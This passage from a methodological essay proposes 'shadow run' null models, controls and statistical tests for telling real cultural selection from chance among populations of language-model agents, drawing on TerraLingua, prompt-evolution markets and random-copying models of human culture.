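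The comparison between Core and Inert is evidence of accumulation, since agents that could read earlier texts built much longer chains of related texts. It does not establish unlimited novelty. No run lasted more than 3,000 steps, and a growing collection of objects that never expire would meet the standard for class 3 dynamics only if new and useful ones kept appearing.

Cognizant opened a public version in July 2026, which runs longer but gives researchers less control. According to Cognizant's *TerraLingua*, users choose each agent's name, motivation, personality and model, and can add objects, so people may be behind much of what happens there, as on Moltbook. Cognizant's *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026) says that none of the behaviours it describes were designed, but in one of its examples the agent that robbed a newborn was named bad_troll, so a user's choices may have prompted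 the robbery.

Cognizant also planted a joke scripture about search rankings. Eight agents read the original, and later generations expanded its six commandments into more than 2,550 practices. Other agents then destroyed nearly all of them, and the surviving text contained advice to tell the truth and respect consent. Planting the scripture makes its descendants easier to trace, but language models often give this advice, so without a parallel world that lacked the scripture, nobody can tell whether the agents would have arrived at it anyway.

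A creed that instructed readers to copy it into everything they wrote is better evidence that text can spread from agent to agent. It reached 587 objects and 128 agents in seven family trees, although repeated copying adds little that is new.

TerraLingua notes that its objects cannot alter the physical world, which limits any open-endedness to what agents think and communicate. It proposes adding tools, food stores and code that changes the environment. At present, an agent born near the end of a run has the same ten possible actions as the founders, however much its predecessors have written.

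## Designing a shadow run for a population of language-model agents

TerraLingua had no neutral shadow for its written culture. Researchers still apply activity statistics to artificial life, as de Pinho and Sinapayen did in 2026, but nobody seems to have published a study that applies either these statistics or a resetting shadow to a population of language-model agents. A shadow run for such a population has to combine methods from other systems, and nobody has tried that combination.

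### A neutral run for evolving prompts

In the nearest published experiment, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. Agents lost money for wrong answers in one version of the market and for every token they wrote in the other. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, the model wrote instructions for a replacement by varying those of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents did not know the payment rule and got no feedback.

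Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent where mistakes cost money, but fell from 37 to 10 percent where tokens cost money, as instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" spread.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version, in which they removed two random agents per round and picked parents at random, while the model kept rewriting instructions. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 percent. With ten runs, this could be chance (p = 0.117 after adjustment for twelve tests). If the rise is real, the model tends to write instructions that improve accuracy even without selection for accuracy. In an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, Claude agents grew more cooperative over ten generations. Pilgrim and colleagues note that this experiment could not rule out a similar bias.

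The neutral version differs slightly from a shadow run because it does not copy the timing of replacements. It replaced 48 agents per run, compared with about 19 in the market that punished mistakes. The extra rewriting probably raised the neutral version's accuracy, so the comparison may understate what selection did in that market. The market that charged for tokens replaced about 49 agents, so it is a fairer comparison. An average of 1.3 of its 20 founding lines of descent survived to the end, compared with 6.7 in the neutral version.

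These agents never read one another's messages, so the experiment covers selection without conversation.

### Random copying in human culture

Researchers who study human culture have long used a similar null model, called random copying. Each newcomer copies the choice of a randomly picked individual, except for a small fraction who invent a new one. Some variants become very common by luck. Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004) found in *Random drift and culture change* that this model can explain the frequencies of first names, archaeological pottery and technology patents.

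Buchanan, Packard and Bedau, in *Darwinian evolution of culture as reflected in patent records*, instead treat more than three million US patents as an evolving population, in which a patent reproduces whenever a new one cites it, and argue that culture evolves much as living things do. Both views could be right, since a process with real preferences can produce the same overall frequencies as random copying. To tell the two processes apart, a researcher has to follow particular variants and check whether they do better than chance would allow.

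Herzog, Bentley and Hahn (2004), in *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds*, used the model this way. Random copying explained the general pattern of popularity among American dog breeds over 50 years, but it did not explain large changes in the popularity of certain breeds. They treat those exceptions as the interesting part.

Random copying can also account for fashions among language-model agents. The agents that De Marzo and colleagues studied on a public wiki gave themselves names such as OpenAIResearchHelperMay08. In the random-copying model, each newcomer assembles a name from three pieces, copying each piece from one of the last 30 names with a probability of 93 percent and otherwise inventing it. The model produces 252 different pieces, compared with 256 on the wiki, and uses the most common piece 477 times, compared with 432. De Marzo and colleagues chose the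 93 percent to match those two numbers, so the model's fit to the rest of the distribution is better evidence for it.

### What counts as the same text

In a world like TerraLingua, a passage of a sentence or two is a workable compromise for the component. Whole texts are harder to use because agents revise them. If each version counts as a new component, hardly anything lasts, and if a text and all its descendants count as one component, agents can add any number of ideas to it without producing a new one. The program labels each passage when an agent writes it. The passage keeps its label when an agent that has the text in its prompt repeats it in a new or revised text.

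The labels follow recorded descent, because similarity is misleading when all the agents run on one model. Two agents may write "Share food with newcomers" because they share that model, without having read each other's texts. A program that compared wording would count this as one passage that had spread, whereas the labels mark it as two separate passages.

Labels miss ideas that agents pass on in new words. Researchers could look for such ideas by giving the model the same prompt many times, with and without the earlier text. If an idea appears in 18 of 20 answers with the text and in 3 of 20 without it, the text probably contributed. If it appears in 18 of 20 either way, the model can produce the idea without the text.

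A passage should count only when agents use it, because a stored file persists whether or not they do. The persistence filter of Dolson and colleagues would not help if it counted stored files as survivors. A researcher could instead count a passage as used in a given period if at least one agent repeated it in its own writing, much as a patent is counted when a new one cites it. This method would miss rules that agents obey without repeating, which would need a separate count of actions.

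### Building the shadow

The shadow could work as follows.

1. Every 50 steps, the program saves the whole world, including the texts and the agents' memories and positions.
2. It starts a shadow from this copy while the real run continues.
3. Whenever an agent in the real run opens a text, an agent in the shadow opens one too, but the program picks the text at random.
4. Whenever an agent in the real run revises or deletes a text, a shadow agent does the same to a random text. The same model writes the revision, with the same instructions.
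5. Births and deaths follow the timing of the real run, but the program picks the parents and the dead at random.
6. After 50 steps, the program records which passages agents used in each run, discards the shadow and starts again from a new copy.

Language-model agents are simple to reset because a model's parameters usually stay fixed, as Cognizant points out, so nearly everything an agent has learned is text that the program can copy. But the copied memories carry over some of the real run's preferences, so if agents remember the last 20 steps, resets should be well over 20 steps apart.

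Two runs from the same copy will diverge even if the program treats them identically, because the model's answers vary. In *Habitats* (2026), a language model writes reward functions for simulated agents, and fixed random seeds control the simulated world but not the model's output. A researcher therefore needs several shadow runs from each copy to see how much the results vary by chance alone.

The designer also has to define "at random". When the agents on the wiki added to a page that was new to them, they chose one from the last 100 edits 89 percent of the time. A page that filled a fifth of that list received about a fifth of the choices. Among equally visible pages that already had a few authors, having more authors made almost no difference. If a shadow picked from all pages on the wiki, a page could get more additions than the shadow predicts just because it was near the top of the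 list. To test whether agents prefer some texts for their content, the shadow should pick only from texts the agent could see, in proportion to how visible each one was.

The program also has to randomise every choice the agents make. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly picking the ones they liked, and had models that can see images do the picking. When the program made all the choices instead, the images resembled everyday objects less (0.080, compared with 0.087) but were just as visually varied (0.612 and 0.614), so variety alone would not have shown that the models' taste mattered. In another version, the program made the choices within each breeding session, but the model still chose the starting image. That version scored 0.082 on resemblance to everyday objects,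 so a little of the model's influence may have remained.

Even in a complete shadow run, a model that revises a text still selects which passages to keep. Comparing the real run with the shadow run therefore measures selection between texts but not selection within them.

### Variation that is not blind

Echo's mutations are blind, meaning they do not lean towards any particular result. So are those in the rebuilt Picbreeder, where the program makes small random changes to the networks that draw the images and the models only choose among the results. In a world of texts, the model also writes the variants, and they lean towards what it tends to write anyway. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) followed chains of 300 model-written changes to computer programs, without selection, and found that the programs grew alike in structure. A standard method that alters programs at random had no comparable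 effect.

The wiki study offers a way to calculate where such a tendency leads. Suppose agents choose between two ways of writing something, A and B, and A has a share ρ of the examples they can see. De Marzo and colleagues describe an agent's probability of writing A as

$$P(A\mid\rho)=\mu_A+(1-\mu_A-\mu_B)\,\rho$$

Here μ_A is the chance that an agent writes A out of habit when it sees only B, and μ_B is the chance of the reverse. If each generation copies the one before, the share of A stops changing when *P* equals ρ, which gives

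$$\rho^*=\frac{\mu_A}{\mu_A+\mu_B}$$

With μ_A at 0.14 and μ_B at 0.07, A ends up with two thirds of all uses from any starting point. If nobody uses A at first, its share rises to 14, 25 and 34 percent in the first three generations. The habit decides the outcome even though neither form is more useful and agents copy whatever they happen to see. For terms that agents had coined on the wiki, the two habit rates, μ_A and μ_B, added up to only 0.09 on average, so the outcome depended much more on who wrote first.

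If the same model writes in both the shadow run and the real run, both have the same tendencies, so subtracting the shadow's results removes whatever those tendencies produce without selection. Rechtsteiner and Bedau's generic neutral model would need less computation, but it could not remove these effects because its mutations have no direction.

However, a selection shadow cannot rule out the training data as a source, so a passage that outlasts its shadow may still paraphrase text from that data. Channon distinguishes self-contained artificial systems from those with ongoing human activity, such as the development of technology. A population of language-model agents fits neither description well, because the model has learned from human writing even if no people take part in the run.

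The agents' choices between texts come from the model too. If every copy of the model tends to choose numbered lists, the agents will choose them more often than in the shadow run, even if no agent influences another. A higher rate than in the shadow run shows that the choices were not random, but the cause may be a preference that the copies share rather than influence between agents.

### Three more controls

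Separating a shared taste from interaction takes further runs, in which agents choose freely but have less contact.

| Control | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated agents with equal computation | All contact between agents | The model prior, the prompt, and the effects of writing and rereading |
| Messages and texts from another run | Any effect of these agents on one another | Exposure to other agents' writing, and a shared taste in texts |
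| One agent continuing its own work | The division into separate agents | A long history to build on |

Each isolated agent has its own library and takes as many turns as before, like the solitary agents in the budget experiment by Zheng and colleagues. *Habitats* includes a comparable baseline, Independent Generation, which keeps the training, tests and survival rules the same. If isolation shortens the prompts, matching the number of model calls is not enough. The program can make up the missing length with the agent's own earlier texts.

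In the second control, agents see a library recorded in a different run, which grows on schedule whatever they do. They can open its texts and write their own, but no other agent reads what they write. If a pattern survives, it required agents to see social material but not to receive responses. The program would have to change names and places in the recording to match the new run, and some agents might still notice that nobody answers them.

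The single agent receives all the turns that the population would have had. It is unlikely to act aimlessly, because agents without a task fell into habits characteristic of their model in the 18 runs of *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025). Those runs lasted only ten cycles, so they don't show what an agent would build over a long history.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Twenty agents that never die share a library for 2,000 steps, and the program resets 19 shadows every 50 steps. It tracks 1,000 passages, all written by step 1,500, for ten intervals each. Counting begins at the first reset after an agent writes a passage, because before that reset the passage cannot be in any shadow and would score a point simply for being new.

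| Passage | Intervals in use, real run | Average in the shadows | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the date on every map" | 8 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| "Greet newcomers by name" | 6 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| A notice at the entrance | 9 | 8.2 | 0.8 |

Agents use the notice most, but they do so in the shadows as well, because everyone passes the entrance.

The researcher sets the threshold before the main run. In a pilot, a typical passage had a 30 percent chance of use per interval when the program picked the texts. The probability that luck puts such a passage to use in at least seven of ten intervals is

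$$\sum_{k=7}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{10-k}\approx 0.011$$

Seven is 4 more than the expected 3, so the researcher requires an excess of at least 4. Only the advice about maps meets that threshold. Channon's threshold, the size of the most negative value in the run, would suit this world less well. Agents can ignore a text for many intervals and then take it up again, so a very negative value may reflect a tendency to avoid the text as well as chance.

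In the real run, 64 of the 1,000 passages reach the threshold. The researcher scores each shadow the same way, against the average of the others, and finds that between 4 and 19 passages reach it, with an average of 11. The excess for the whole run is therefore 64 − 11 = 53 passages.

### One run is one observation

If *n* is the number of shadows and *b* is the number that score at least as high as the real run, the one-sided rank p-value is

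$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+n}$$

None of the 19 shadows reaches 64, so p is 1/20, or 0.05, the smallest value that 19 shadows can give. This p is approximate because every reset carries forward the events of the real run and never those of a shadow.

Passages from the same text are correlated, so the 1,000 passages are not independent observations. Treating them as independent would give a p-value below 10⁻²⁵, even though a single popular text with 60 passages could produce nearly the whole result. Pilgrim and colleagues avoided this mistake by basing their tests on ten runs per condition rather than on their agents' 1,751 evolved prompts, because prompts within a run share ancestors.

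With 99 shadows the p-value could fall to 0.01, though it would still concern a single history. Bedau and colleagues likewise apply their classes to one run at first, and to a system only if repeated runs agree. The researcher in the example therefore repeats everything eight times and adds the three controls, each with shadows of its own. These are the averages:

| Condition | Passages above the threshold | Average in the shadows | Excess |
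|---|---|---|---|
| Shared library | 61 | 11 | 50 |
| Isolated agents | 33 | 11 | 22 |
| Library from another run | 41 | 11 | 30 |
| One agent | 36 | 11 | 25 |

Isolated agents return to some of their own passages far more often than chance would predict, which produces an excess of 22 passages without any contact between agents. Showing them writing from other agents that cannot respond raises the excess to 30. The remaining 20 appear only when the agents share a library that they are all changing. This division is rough because the effects may not be additive.

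Suppose the shared library beats the library from another run in all eight sets. If the two conditions were equally likely to win each set, the probability of this would be 1/256, or about 0.004. The probability of at least six wins would be 37/256, or about 0.14, so six wins would be weak evidence of a difference.

With eight wins out of eight, we would conclude that agents selected among the texts and that interaction strengthened the selection. If the single agent had also reached 50, the selection would be just as real, but we would not need a population to explain it. In both cases, the model may have learned how to date maps from its training data.

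### What it would cost

Twenty agents take 40,000 turns in 2,000 steps. A real run and 19 shadow runs therefore need up to 800,000 model calls, if each turn takes one. This is feasible, since Baumann and Starnini used more than twice as many for a single political post.

Tokens may be the tighter limit. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports that a typical run of 100 iterations made about 134 calls and used 1.7 million prompt tokens and 535,000 output tokens. At that rate, 800,000 calls would use about 10 billion prompt tokens and 3 billion output tokens, although short notes should need far fewer tokens than computer programs.

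Giving every condition 19 shadows in all eight sets would take 25.6 million calls. The controls need shadows only to compute an average, so four each might be enough, which would reduce the total to 11.2 million. The researcher can also start with checks that need no extra calls. For claims about unlimited novelty, Channon recommends first looking at the total activity in the real run, because if that levels off there is no reason to build a shadow.

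Another check could follow the shuffled shadow that Standish used for Ecolab. A program could take the log of the real run and replace each text an agent opened with one chosen at random from the texts that agent could see. Comparing the two logs would show whether agents opened some texts more often than they would by chance. It would not show what the agents would have written after reading different texts, so the full shadow needs the model.

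### Why no run is long enough

Suppose that the excess of 53 passages in the first run divides into 17, 14, 12 and 10 over four equal periods. Two different curves round to exactly these numbers, with *k* running from 0 to 3:

$$16.6\times 0.85^{k}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{16.6}{1+0.2k}$$

The total will never exceed about 111 passages if the first curve continues, but will grow without limit, though more and more slowly, if the second does. Even the second curve would not meet the definition that Bedau and colleagues use for Echo, because the average number of new passages per period tends to zero.

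A run ten times as long would separate these two curves, but other pairs of curves would fit the longer record equally well. A change in the world could also end the novelty after the last step, for example if the library grew too large for agents to search. A researcher could report only that new passages were still outlasting their shadows when the run stopped.
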